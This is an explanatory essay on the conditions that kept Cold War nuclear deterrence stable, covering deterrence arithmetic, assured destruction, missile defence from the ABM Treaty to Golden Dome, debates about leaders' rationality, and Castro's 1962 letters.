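# The conditions that made Cold War nuclear deterrence stable, and which of them fail against small groups and AI systems

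## How nuclear deterrence works and what it requires

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. From the 1950s to 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on this threat. They never fought a direct war, though scholars still disagree about how much the weapons contributed to that peace. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2013) estimates that the world's nuclear powers had produced some 125,000 warheads by 2013, and that all but about 3 percent were American, Soviet or Russian.

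A state can deter by punishment or by denial. Deterrence by punishment prevents an act by threatening a loss greater than the act's gain. Deterrence by denial prevents it by making it unlikely to succeed, as a steel door deters a burglar who doesn't fear the police. The political scientist Glenn Snyder tried to fit deterrence and defence into one theory in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), but most Cold War theorists concentrated on punishment and neglected denial, as Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Deterrence by Denial* points out.

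Nuclear missiles are hard to stop. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour, and for most of that time its warheads travel through space among decoys. A defender can tell warheads from decoys only in the last minute, when even a successful interception may devastate the city below. Branislav Slantchev (2014) concludes in his lecture notes *National Security Strategy* that a country could therefore lose most of its forces and still destroy the winner. Before 1945, a state generally had to beat an enemy's armed forces before it could inflict its worst harm on the enemy's people, but nuclear weapons removed that step.

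The order of attacks therefore matters a great deal. A first strike is a nuclear attack that opens a war, usually to destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first strike. Strategists also classify attacks by target. Counterforce attacks aim at the enemy's nuclear weapons and the means of commanding them, while countervalue attacks aim at what a society values, mainly its cities, people and industry.

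American policy emphasized each kind of target at different times. In his "No Cities" speech of June 1962, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara proposed that the aim in a nuclear war should be "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population". He soon played the idea down, and by the time of his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) he based American security on "assured destruction", the ability to do unacceptable damage to any aggressor even after a surprise attack. When each side can destroy the other's society even after being struck first, the condition is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

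### A short timeline

- 1945 to 1949: The United States alone had the atomic bomb, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. For some time afterwards Soviet bombs threatened Western Europe much more than America. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the Soviet Union followed in 1953 with a much smaller one.
- 1957: On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The rocket alarmed Americans more than the satellite did, since, as the National Park Service explains, a similar launch could deliver a bomb to an American city in under an hour. The U.S. State Department's *Sputnik, 1957* describes how politicians then exploited the fear of a "missile gap" in the 1960 presidential election.
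- October 1962: An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" of the island and demanded the removal of the missiles, and American forces went to DEFCON 2, an alert level that meant war was imminent. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, offered in one letter to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, and in a second he also demanded the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly answered only the first letter, while his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador in secret that the Jupiters would go as well. Khrushchev gave way on 28 October, ending what the U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962* calls the closest the two superpowers came to nuclear conflict.
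- About 1970: The Soviet arsenal drew roughly level. A memorandum that the Nixon Foundation describes in *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) put Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at 900 in 1968 and expected the total to pass the American one, which stood at 1,054, by 1970. The U.S. Defense Department's official history, *SALT II*, defines parity by what would remain after an attack: both sides could absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable damage. It has parity in place by May 1972, when the two governments signed their first agreements limiting strategic arms.
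- 1991: The Soviet Union broke up in December, and the two-sided standoff ended with it.

### One inequality

A single line of arithmetic holds most of the logic. Deterrence works when

(r − f) × D > G

G is the attacker's gain and D is its loss from retaliation. r is the chance of retaliation if it attacks, and f is the chance that the other side strikes it even if it doesn't. All four are the attacker's own estimates, since a threat it does not believe has no effect on its choice. G already allows for the chance that the attack fails, so denial works by lowering G, while punishment works by changing the left-hand side.

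Many simple accounts of deterrence leave out the possibility that an enemy will be punished even if it holds back. This matters because punishment can deter only those who expect to avoid it by holding back. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of a man with a gun who says "One more step and I shoot." The threat works only with the unspoken assurance that he will not shoot if the other person stops. An enemy who expects to be attacked whatever it does has more reason to strike, and to strike soon.

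The inequality above comes from a comparison in Daniel Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). Ellsberg, then at the RAND Corporation, reduced the decision to two options, "Wait" and "Strike". Continued peace is assigned a value of 0. Waiting brings the loss D with probability f, so it is worth −fD. Striking brings G, but also the loss D with probability r, so it is worth G − rD. Waiting is better when −fD > G − rD, which rearranges to the inequality above.

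Sixty years later, a model of cyberattacks led to the same conclusion. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) showed that deterrence depends on how much an attack would raise the attacker's chance of suffering retaliation. They set the harm from retaliation at 1, so an attacker is deterred when this increase, r − f, exceeds its gain from attacking, G.

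Retaliation depends on three things going right, so r = s × a × w:

- s is the chance that enough of the victim's forces survive the attack and get through to their targets.
- a is the chance that the victim detects the attack and identifies the attacker.
- w is the chance that the victim then has the will to respond.

McNamara insisted in 1967 that an aggressor must believe in both the defender's capability (s) and its will (w) to retaliate. Attribution (a) seemed assured with missiles. William Lynn, then the U.S. Deputy Secretary of Defense, said in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally does not (quoted in Baliga et al.).

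If D is very large, even a doubtful threat can be enough to deter an attack. Suppose that G = 10, D = 1,000, s = 0.9, a = 0.99, w = 0.5 and f = 0.01. Then r is 0.4455, r − f is 0.4355, and the expected penalty for attacking is 435.5. That is more than forty times the gain of 10, even though the victim is as likely as not to do nothing. The chance of a response, w, could drop to about 2.2 percent before the attack became worthwhile.

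The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured w for a real government in a crisis. They show that deterrence fails in different ways depending on which term changes.

| Change from the example | r − f | Expected penalty | Does it exceed G = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4355 | 435.5 | Yes |
| D falls to 20 | 0.4355 | 8.7 | No |
| a falls to 0.04 | 0.008 | 8 | No |
| f rises to 0.44 | 0.0055 | 5.5 | No |
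| s falls to 0.1 and f rises to 0.04 | 0.0095 | 9.5 | No |

A low D is the hardest failure to repair. Since r − f can never exceed 1, punishment cannot deter an attacker whose possible loss, D, is smaller than the gain, however certain the retaliation. An attacker without cities or territory may have that little to lose. The size of D stops mattering as a approaches zero, because the victim then has nobody to punish. The same terms apply whether the attacker is a state, a small group or an AI system, though their values may differ.

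As f rises towards r, restraint loses its advantage. Ellsberg's "critical risk" is the estimated probability of an enemy strike at which a government becomes indifferent between waiting and striking. In the notation used here it equals r − G/D, or 0.4355 in the example, so a government would have to think an enemy attack almost as likely as not before it preferred to go first. But if the other side's forces are exposed and s is only 0.1, the critical risk drops below 4 percent, and an ambiguous radar signal might be enough to make striking first seem better. Ellsberg was partly formalising the argument of his RAND colleague Albert Wohlstetter that a retaliatory force must be able to survive an attack to deter one.

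Adding weapons can therefore weaken deterrence. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. The missiles would add little to r, because a Soviet first strike would destroy most of them. But they would be useful for an American first strike, and Soviet planners who noticed this would raise their estimate of f.

### Two meanings of "stable"

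Strategists describe deterrence as stable in two senses. The first, crisis stability, means that neither side gains by striking first, even when it thinks war is near. James Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, ties this to one motive for striking first, the fear that the other side is about to use its own weapons. The second sense is that a false alarm, a crash or a disobedient officer should not be able to start a war. Schelling had both in mind when he wrote in 1961 that deterrence is more stable the less "accidents, alarms, and mischief" can upset it. Benjamin Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces this thinking to Schelling's training in macroeconomics, where he studied whether an economy settles down again after a shock.

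The two do not always occur together. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance during the Cold War*, an outline of the period, measures the first kind. It calculates each side's penalty for waiting, which is the damage it would suffer if struck first minus the damage it would suffer from retaliation if it struck first. It then multiplies the two penalties. A large product indicates instability and occurs only if both sides lose by waiting. By this measure, the balance was unstable from 1953 to 1961 and stable from 1962 to 1967, when the United States was far ahead. Yet the Cuban missile crisis occurred in 1962. Slantchev recounts that during the crisis an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles that their pilots could fire. He still thinks the many safeguards kept the danger of accidental war slight, and he worries more about deliberate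 decisions made under fear or on bad information.

Measures that help one kind of stability can harm the other. Wilson reports that by October 1957, the U.S. Strategic Air Command was putting up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert so that a surprise attack could not catch them on the ground. This raised s, but it also meant that bombers might take off on a false warning. The following spring, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake such flights for a real attack and launch their own.

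### What the inequality leaves out

The formula's most serious simplification is probably that it uses the same D for a first strike and for retaliation. A country usually loses more in a full first strike than in retaliation from a damaged enemy, so the temptation to strike first is stronger than the formula implies. The formula also treats s, a and w as independent, although a government unsure who attacked it may lose the will to respond. Nor is peace always worth 0. Ellsberg noted that a losing limited war or an uprising at home could make waiting look worse, and a desperate attack look better by comparison.

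An attack might still come even when the inequality holds. Ellsberg gave three reasons: outsiders may have misjudged the attacker's estimates, those estimates may change, or the attack may result from impulse, poor coordination or unauthorised action by subordinates. He wrote of his scheme that "at most, it is a machine for asking useful questions". Acton adds emotion, pressure and bad advice, which Cold War modellers tended to neglect because they could not quantify them. A wide margin helps with some of these problems because only a larger disturbance can reverse the inequality.

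### The conditions

Eight conditions, to the extent that they held, kept the terms of the inequality favourable to deterrence during the Cold War. Other lists are shorter; the political scientist Scott Sagan lists three requirements.

- Something to lose: the attacker needs cities, people or territory that retaliation can reach, or D is small.
- Leaders who care about losing it: D restrains only those who feel the loss and weigh it against G.
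- Forces that survive a first strike: they keep s high, and they lower f because a side with safe weapons has less need to use them early.
- Believable threats: the attacker must think w is well above zero.
- Warning and attribution: these determine a, and false alarms add to f.
- Communication: each side can make clear what would bring retaliation, which supports w, and what would not, which holds down f.
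- Knowledge of the other's arsenal: it gives the attacker a realistic idea of s and keeps rumours of a hidden build-up from inflating f.
- A small number of players: with only two, a is close to 1, while every further nuclear state adds a suspect and another possible source of f.

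## Cities and territory as hostages

A government that threatens punishment needs something to punish, and against a territorial state the obvious target is its cities. Their locations are known, they cannot move, and the rulers depend on them for taxes, workers, soldiers and their own offices. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) explains that urban targets are more or less constant, so anyone who knows the attacking force can estimate the damage. Damage to missile silos is much less predictable because engineers can strengthen a silo in ways they cannot strengthen a city such as Leningrad. An American missile that could destroy a Soviet silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch would probably fail if the silo were strengthened to 2,000.

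Soviet civil defence plans called for evacuating cities in a crisis. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for Congress, reports official estimates of 50 to 100 million Soviet deaths, or 20 to 40 percent of the population, if no one evacuated. Evacuation might have saved many of those people, but the factories and railways would have remained, and American forces would have gone on alert when they saw Moscow emptying.

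### The power to hurt

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguishes taking something by force from making an enemy give it up. An army can seize a hill whatever the defenders want, but a threat to hurt them works only if they care about what they would lose. Carrying out the threat gains the attacker nothing, but the prospect of damage can change what the defenders do if they have a way to avoid it. The attacker therefore has to know what the other side values.

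Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, compared the balance of terror to the old practice of exchanging hostages. A ruler who sent his son to live at a rival's court gave the rival a reason to believe his promises, even if neither man trusted the other. With nuclear missiles, each population is a hostage at home because the other side can reach it there. The arrangement depends on some shared interest. Schelling noted that there would be none in a war of extermination, but that in almost any other conflict there are outcomes both sides would hate.

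Cities are useful as hostages only while they survive. This was one attraction of McNamara's "No Cities" proposal of 1962, since Soviet cities that survived the first days of a war would still give Moscow a reason to stop. The hostage logic also reverses ordinary moral judgements about weapons. Schelling regarded missiles that can only kill civilians as more defensive than those that can destroy enemy missiles, because only the second kind gives its owner a reason to fire first.

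### How much was enough

An American war plan of 1948 called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. By the early 1960s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, and McNamara needed a reason to stop buying more, so he defined "assured destruction" as the ability to destroy a set percentage of the Soviet Union's population and industry.

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's standard for how much of the Soviet Union US forces must be able to destroy kept changing. In November 1962 he suggested to Kennedy that losing 25 percent of its people, about 55 million, and more than two-thirds of its industry would destroy the Soviet Union as a national society. A year later, the standard was 150 cities, 30 percent of the population (68 million deaths) and half of industry, according to the budget director's *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*. The best-known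 version is 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces a passage in which two former Pentagon analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, described this version as a "judgment" that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted.

Enthoven and Smith also published the Pentagon's 1968 estimates of what one-megaton weapons would do to the Soviet Union. The last column is derived from the second.

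| Weapons delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per extra 100 weapons (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | 37 |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 15 |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 11 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 5.5 |

The curve flattens because the first weapons go to the largest cities and each later one hits a smaller target. McNamara said of an earlier version of the table that beyond about 850 warheads, the attack would be reaching towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Industry was more concentrated than population, so industrial losses level off sooner, and going from 400 weapons to 800 destroys one more percent of industry.

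These figures were less exact than they look. In the earlier version, 100 weapons would kill 25 million people and destroy half of Soviet industry. McNamara said in his 1967 speech that 400 weapons would destroy over a third of the population, while the table published a few months later gives 30 percent. But the curve flattened at about the same point each time, and the argument about spending depended on that.

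If 200 to 400 delivered weapons met the test, further purchases needed some other justification. Gordon used this reasoning in 1963 to question buying more Minuteman missiles than the 950 already approved. Holding to that number would have cut $571 million from the next budget. McNamara eventually stopped at 1,000. Delivered weapons in the table are those that survive a Soviet attack, work properly and get past any defences, so the United States had to own many more than 400.

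The criterion governed weapons purchases much more than targeting. Leitenberg found from declassified records that American war plans had been essentially counterforce since the early 1950s. The curve flattens because of where Soviet citizens lived, so the criterion did not measure how much Soviet leaders feared losing them.

### Why a shield can look like preparation for attack

In a hostage exchange, a country that protects its own people is taking its hostage back. This alarmed planners because a defence can be far more useful to a country that strikes first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them builds a defence that can stop 150. If the other country attacks with everything, 850 warheads still arrive and the defence makes little difference. But if the defended country strikes first and destroys 850 warheads on the ground, its defence can stop all of the remaining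 150.

In the inequality, the shield lowers D, the loss its owner would suffer from retaliation. A rival that sees this raises its estimate of f, the chance of being struck even if it holds back, whether or not the owner intends to attack.

Soviet leaders did not at first accept this reasoning. By 1966 they were building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, and in February 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told reporters in London that such a system was meant to save lives and did not cause an arms race. The American response suggests that it did contribute to one. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the 1968 budget, recommended decoys and other "penetration aids" for the Minuteman force and a new submarine missile, Poseidon, with several warheads each. McNamara argued that these would preserve assured destruction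 even if the Soviet Union spent $25 billion on a nationwide defence.

McNamara was nearly as sceptical of an American shield. One option in the memorandum was a defence strong enough to keep American deaths very low against the heaviest possible Soviet attack, whatever the Soviet Union did in response. He rejected it as very expensive and probably infeasible. His analysts had compared having no defence with defending 25 or 52 cities, and according to the State Department they expected very many deaths on both sides in every case.

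Neither the American nor the Soviet government ever became comfortable with mutual vulnerability. In *Hope Springs Eternal*, Milne (2017) traced both governments' assessments through the archives. She found that a durable balance was technically in place by the early to mid-1960s, but neither government ever reached a steady consensus that it would last, and both kept looking for a way out of their vulnerability. This counts against the idea that mutual vulnerability worked because the two sides had agreed to it, though it could still restrain them while they looked.

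### The ABM Treaty

The two countries came closest to agreement in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed in Moscow in May 1972. It banned missile defence of a country's whole territory. Each country could keep two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow system. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, but shut down its defence there in 1976.

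The permitted sites closely follow the hostage logic. Interceptors around silos help a retaliatory force survive, and those around a capital may give leaders time to order retaliation. Both raise s, the chance that retaliation gets through, without protecting most of the population. With only 100 interceptors against thousands of warheads, neither side could hope to save its cities. The treaty also removed a reason to build more offensive weapons, since neither side had to overwhelm a large missile defense. It did not stop the growth in warheads, which had other causes as well.

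President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left in June 2002. He argued that the main danger now came from small hostile states, and that a limited defence might work against them. In a May 2001 speech, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, he called the reliance on retaliation a "grim premise" and said that American security should rest on something more. The United States then put a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to defend against North Korea.

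Vladimir Putin called the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security, which was reasonable because Russia had thousands of warheads. In 2018, however, he presented new weapons, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as an answer to American missile defence. Russian planners were evidently considering how that system might develop.

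### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defence of the American homeland, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". McNamara had rejected such a defence, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had banned it.

The near-term plan is narrower. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said it was prioritising defence against attacks by "rogue" nations and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's decision-makers. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a plan to link existing systems by 2028 and then add new technologies, such as directed-energy weapons, by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The Pentagon wants a first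 working capability by the summer of 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would fully meet the president's order. The Pentagon wanted most of the program's 2027 funding, $17.1 billion, to come through a special budget bill. DefenseScoop reported that Senate appropriators objected to that method in November and offered $9.4 billion on top of the roughly $400 million in the regular request.

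Even a $1.2 trillion Golden Dome would leave American cities exposed to Russia. Its 7,800 orbiting interceptors could engage only ten targets at once, largely because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The Congressional Budget Office judged that a full-scale attack by a major power could overwhelm the system (DefenseScoop, 2026). The office also said the shield might encourage such large attacks while deterring small ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

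So the United States and Russia remain vulnerable to each other for now. A defence against decapitation may even strengthen deterrence, for the same reason that the ABM Treaty allowed interceptors around a capital. The second stage is harder to judge. China's arsenal is much smaller than Russia's, and Chinese planners deciding today how many missiles to build have to guess what the United States will have in 2035.

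### What did the Soviet leaders value?

Assured destruction assumed that Soviet rulers would find the loss of a quarter of their people intolerable. Albert Wohlstetter had doubted such assumptions before McNamara took office. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), he pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered extremely well. A Soviet government that faced a revolt in its empire or expected an American strike might see a surprise attack as the smaller risk if the attack could keep Soviet losses below that level. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a RAND critique of "minimum deterrence", raised the same objection to the view that a threat to kill 10 million Russians was enough.

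The comparison with the war has limits. Those 20 million people died because Germany invaded, not because Soviet leaders accepted their deaths in exchange for some gain. The losses were also spread over four years, while allies sent supplies and much of Soviet industry was out of reach beyond the Urals. By the Pentagon's 1968 figures, 100 delivered weapons would have killed nearly twice as many people, most of them very quickly, and destroyed 59 percent of industry. Wohlstetter's argument is strong when applied to a force that could deliver only a handful of warheads after being attacked, but much weaker when applied to one that could be sure of delivering hundreds.

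In the 1970s some strategists came to believe that the United States was threatening the wrong things. In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B reviewed American intelligence on Soviet strategy, and its conclusions influenced later official estimates. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) recounts that, according to these estimates, Moscow rejected American ideas of stability and saw mutual assured destruction as neither desirable nor lasting. Stalin's government had let millions of its own citizens starve and shot or imprisoned millions more, and his successors had built deep bunkers for themselves. The strategists thought Soviet leaders might care less about the population than about their own survival, the Communist Party's control and the army that upheld it.

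President Jimmy Carter's Presidential Directive 59, signed on 25 July 1980, moved American planning in this direction. It called for options to attack Soviet nuclear forces, command posts, conventional armies and the industries that directly supported them in war, and for a reserve force that could survive a long conflict. The directive was part of what Sandia's *US Strategic Nuclear Policy* calls Carter's "countervailing" strategy. Defense Secretary Harold Brown defended it as a threat to what Soviet leaders valued most, including their political and military control. Attacking cities remained one of several options.

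The case for the directive assumed only that Soviet leaders, even if they cared about their people, might value the regime more, or might believe they could lose many citizens and still rule the country afterwards. They could not expect to keep ruling if the regime itself was a target. The directive's supporters also thought a president would be more willing to order strikes on military targets than on cities.

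Those who favoured minimum deterrence replied that the Soviet leaders already had far too much to lose. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that any real political leader would see a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of his cities as a catastrophic blunder. On this view, a sure ability to destroy cities was enough to deter them, and long target lists mainly served to justify more weapons. Killing the Soviet leaders could also leave nobody with the authority to stop the war.

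Paul Nitze, a veteran official and a leading critic of minimum deterrence, argued that it could fail because American cities were hostages too. If the Soviets attacked only American missiles, he argued, a president might not retaliate, in order to spare the cities still standing. In Leitenberg's summary of the exchange, Bundy and his allies answered that no Soviet leader could count on such restraint.

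The two target lists overlapped more than participants in the debate implied. The Soviet government, the party's headquarters, the secret police and many military commands were in Moscow, among about eight million people. A strike there, whether aimed at the regime or the city, would have killed much of the population and destroyed most of what the regime used to govern. The dispute mattered most for bunkers and military forces outside the cities, where holding the regime at risk required more weapons, greater accuracy and better intelligence than assured destruction did.

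## Leaders who valued survival and weighed costs

Bundy and Nitze disagreed about which losses would deter the Soviet leaders, but both assumed that those leaders would weigh losses against gains before acting. Theorists call this the rationality assumption, though they have meant at least three different things by it.

The most demanding definition of rationality comes from economics. A leader assigns a value and a probability to every possible outcome and picks the option with the highest expected value. Ellsberg's comparison of waiting and striking treats leaders this way. A weaker definition requires only that a leader has consistent preferences, so that if he prefers A to B and B to C he also prefers A to C, and that he chooses the option he expects to turn out best. Neither definition restricts what he wants. A ruler who prefers his country's destruction to compromise can satisfy both,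 and threatening to destroy his country will not deter him.

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who argued that nuclear weapons keep the peace, required less calculation from leaders but assumed more about their goals. They need only be sensitive to losses and want their states to survive. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), Waltz argued that before a conventional war a government has to guess who will win and how great the losses will be, and it often guesses wrong. With nuclear weapons it needs only "easy calculations of what one country can do to another" (quoted in Zatsepina, *Waltzing into uncertainty*, 2025).

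Waltz's version comes closest to what deterrence needs, because when the expected penalty far exceeds the gain, a leader can miscalculate badly and still be deterred. In the earlier example, the expected penalty for attacking was 435.5 and the gain was 10. Suppose a leader thinks the gain is twice its true size, the damage he would suffer is half its true size, and attacking raises the risk of retaliation by only a quarter of the true amount. He still expects a penalty of about 54 for a gain of 20, so he does not attack. The wide margin does not protect against a leader who feels sure that his victim lacks the will to respond, because he sets w close to zero.

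Deterrence needs a leader for whom nothing he could gain by attacking would come close to making up for the destruction of his country or regime, and whose estimate of the risk is not wildly wrong. The leader must also control the weapons, a condition theorists often leave unstated. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without permission from Moscow. In letters collected in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Khrushchev and Castro, 1962), Khrushchev and Castro were still arguing about it the next day, and Khrushchev wrote as if the Cubans had fired.

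### Misjudgement and wishful thinking

Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), argued that statesmen fit new evidence to what they already believe and underestimate how threatening they look to others. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein added that a leader in trouble at home, or in a worsening position abroad, may persuade himself that a challenge will succeed because he needs it to. Argentina's generals invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 believing that Britain would not fight for them.

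McNamara found the same kind of error on both sides of the Cuban missile crisis. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Four Miscalculations Almost Equaled One Nuclear War* (2001), he lists four mistakes:

- The Soviet and Cuban governments expected an American invasion that, he insisted, neither he nor Kennedy had intended before the missiles arrived.
- American officials thought the Soviet Union would never move nuclear warheads outside its own territory.
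- Soviet leaders thought they could install the missiles in secret and that the United States would do nothing when it found out.
- Most of Kennedy's advisers wanted to attack Cuba, in the belief that it held no warheads and that the Soviets would not respond militarily anywhere.

Cuba had about 162 nuclear warheads during the missile crisis, some 90 of them for short-range weapons that could have hit an invasion force. McNamara learned this only in 1992. The advisers who wanted to attack cared about the danger of nuclear war and weighed the consequences, but they misjudged them. Sensitivity to consequences is therefore not enough by itself to make deterrence stable.

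Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal answered Lebow and Stein in 1989. They argued that studies of crises include only cases in which deterrence is already in trouble. A government that considers a challenge but decides against it because the odds are poor leaves no crisis to study. They also argued that the theory predicts what leaders choose without describing how they think. Both points are sound, and they undermine any attempt to estimate from crises how often deterrence fails. They are less reassuring about nuclear weapons, because a single failure could outweigh a long run of successes.

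Lebow and Stein's work also bears on Ellsberg's remark that peace is not always worth zero. If a leader expects to lose L by staying at peace, deterrence requires (r − f) × D > G + L. In the example, L would have to exceed 425, more than two-fifths of the damage from nuclear retaliation, before attacking looked better. An unpopular government facing a recession would expect a far smaller loss than that, but a government that expects a foreign army to overthrow it next week might expect one that large.

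### Opponents with other values

In *Redefining “Stability” for the New Post-Cold War Era* (2021), Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, calls the American theory of stability narrow and parochial. He traces it to civilians who reasoned that no sensible leader would risk nuclear retaliation for anything short of national survival, and who expected Soviet leaders to be sensible in the same way. He argues that a government set on recovering lost territory might accept risks that an American strategist would think absurd.

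General Anami, Japan's war minister, is one possible example of a leader who did not value his nation's survival. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he argued against surrender by asking whether it would not be "wondrous" for the nation to be destroyed "like a beautiful flower". Cummings quotes the remark in *'People, ideas, machines' II*, a commentary on one of Payne's books. But a minister's contempt for survival matters only if he makes the decision, and the emperor decided to surrender. Anami signed the surrender decree with the rest of the cabinet and then killed himself.

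Payne wants to make room for missile defences and counterforce weapons, which are considered destabilising under the older theory. He is right that American theorists had little evidence about the people they hoped to deter, but this does not show that those people could not be deterred. Soviet leaders repeatedly backed away from war with the United States.

Governments that fear nuclear war equally may still misunderstand each other's threats. Zatsepina describes a Russian idea of "strategic deterrence" that includes continuous military and non-military pressure, in peacetime and war, and allows for early escalation. A NATO officer may mistake a Russian warning for preparation for an attack. Zatsepina still accepts that nuclear states behave as though deterrence works.

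### Would a rational leader retaliate?

Jervis and Payne doubted that real leaders were as rational as the theory required. The political scientist Frank Zagare thought the theory failed even if leaders were that rational.

Suppose a challenger can either wait, which leaves both sides at 0, or seize something worth 10 to each side. The defender can then give way and lose 10, or start a war in which each side loses 1,000. A rational defender gives way, and a rational challenger foresees this and goes ahead. Making the war more destructive only gives the defender a stronger reason to yield.

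Zagare accused classical theorists of inconsistency because they assume that leaders are rational when considering an attack but irrational when deciding whether to retaliate. He and Marc Kilgour proposed a replacement in *Perfect Deterrence* (2000), named after the "perfect" equilibrium in game theory, which excludes any threat that a player would not want to carry out when the time came. In their theory, a threat is credible only to the extent that the defender may prefer fighting to giving way. They call a defender with that preference "hard", and the challenger usually cannot be sure whether it faces one.

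If p is the chance that the defender is hard, the challenger expects 10 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p from the seizure. This value is negative once p passes 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. A small doubt is therefore enough to deter, which is close to what Bundy believed for other reasons. The two theories differ more in their advice. In perfect deterrence theory, war must be destructive enough to deter, but more destruction than that adds nothing and can make the threat harder to believe. The theory also gives great weight to how satisfied the challenger is with the status quo. Zagare and Kilgour therefore favoured small arsenals and reciprocal diplomacy.

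One reply is that revenge can be rational. A leader whose cities have been destroyed may want to hit back, and that is compatible with having consistent preferences. Zagare could agree, since such a leader is a hard defender. He objected to a theory in which all-out war is always everyone's worst outcome, yet everyone believes the threat of it. The inequality has a similar gap. It includes w, the probability of retaliation as the attacker sees it, but no reason why anyone would order that retaliation. Schelling's answer was a threat that leaves something to chance.

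### Castro's letter

On 26 October 1962 Fidel Castro wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours, most likely an air strike. But if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever". This wording is from the Kennedy Library's translation, *Fidel Castro's Letter* (1962). *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev*, translated from a copy in the Russian archives, is softer and has him only "considering" that step.

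Khrushchev replied to Castro on 30 October that a first strike would be "the start of a thermonuclear world war" and that Cuba would burn first. He added, "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die". When the Soviet ambassador, Alekseev, delivered the reply, Castro complained that Moscow had misread him. He said he had proposed striking first only if the Americans attacked and Soviet soldiers were dying beside Cubans, not during the crisis itself. Alekseev (1962), in *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry*, reports telling Castro that Moscow had fully understood this condition.

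Castro acknowledged what would have followed. "We would have been annihilated", he wrote to Khrushchev on 31 October, in a letter quoted in dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*. Thirty years later McNamara asked him what he had expected to happen to Cuba if the Soviets had followed his advice. Castro said he had expected its total destruction, according to Comstock's *Castro's Big Nuclear Secret*.

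In his private *Notes of N.S. Khrushchev* (1962), Khrushchev attributed the proposal to desperation, which fits the letter better than madness does. Castro expected an invasion to end his government, which made L enormous, and he feared that the Americans would follow it with a nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union, which made f high. If both beliefs were right, little could have been saved through restraint.

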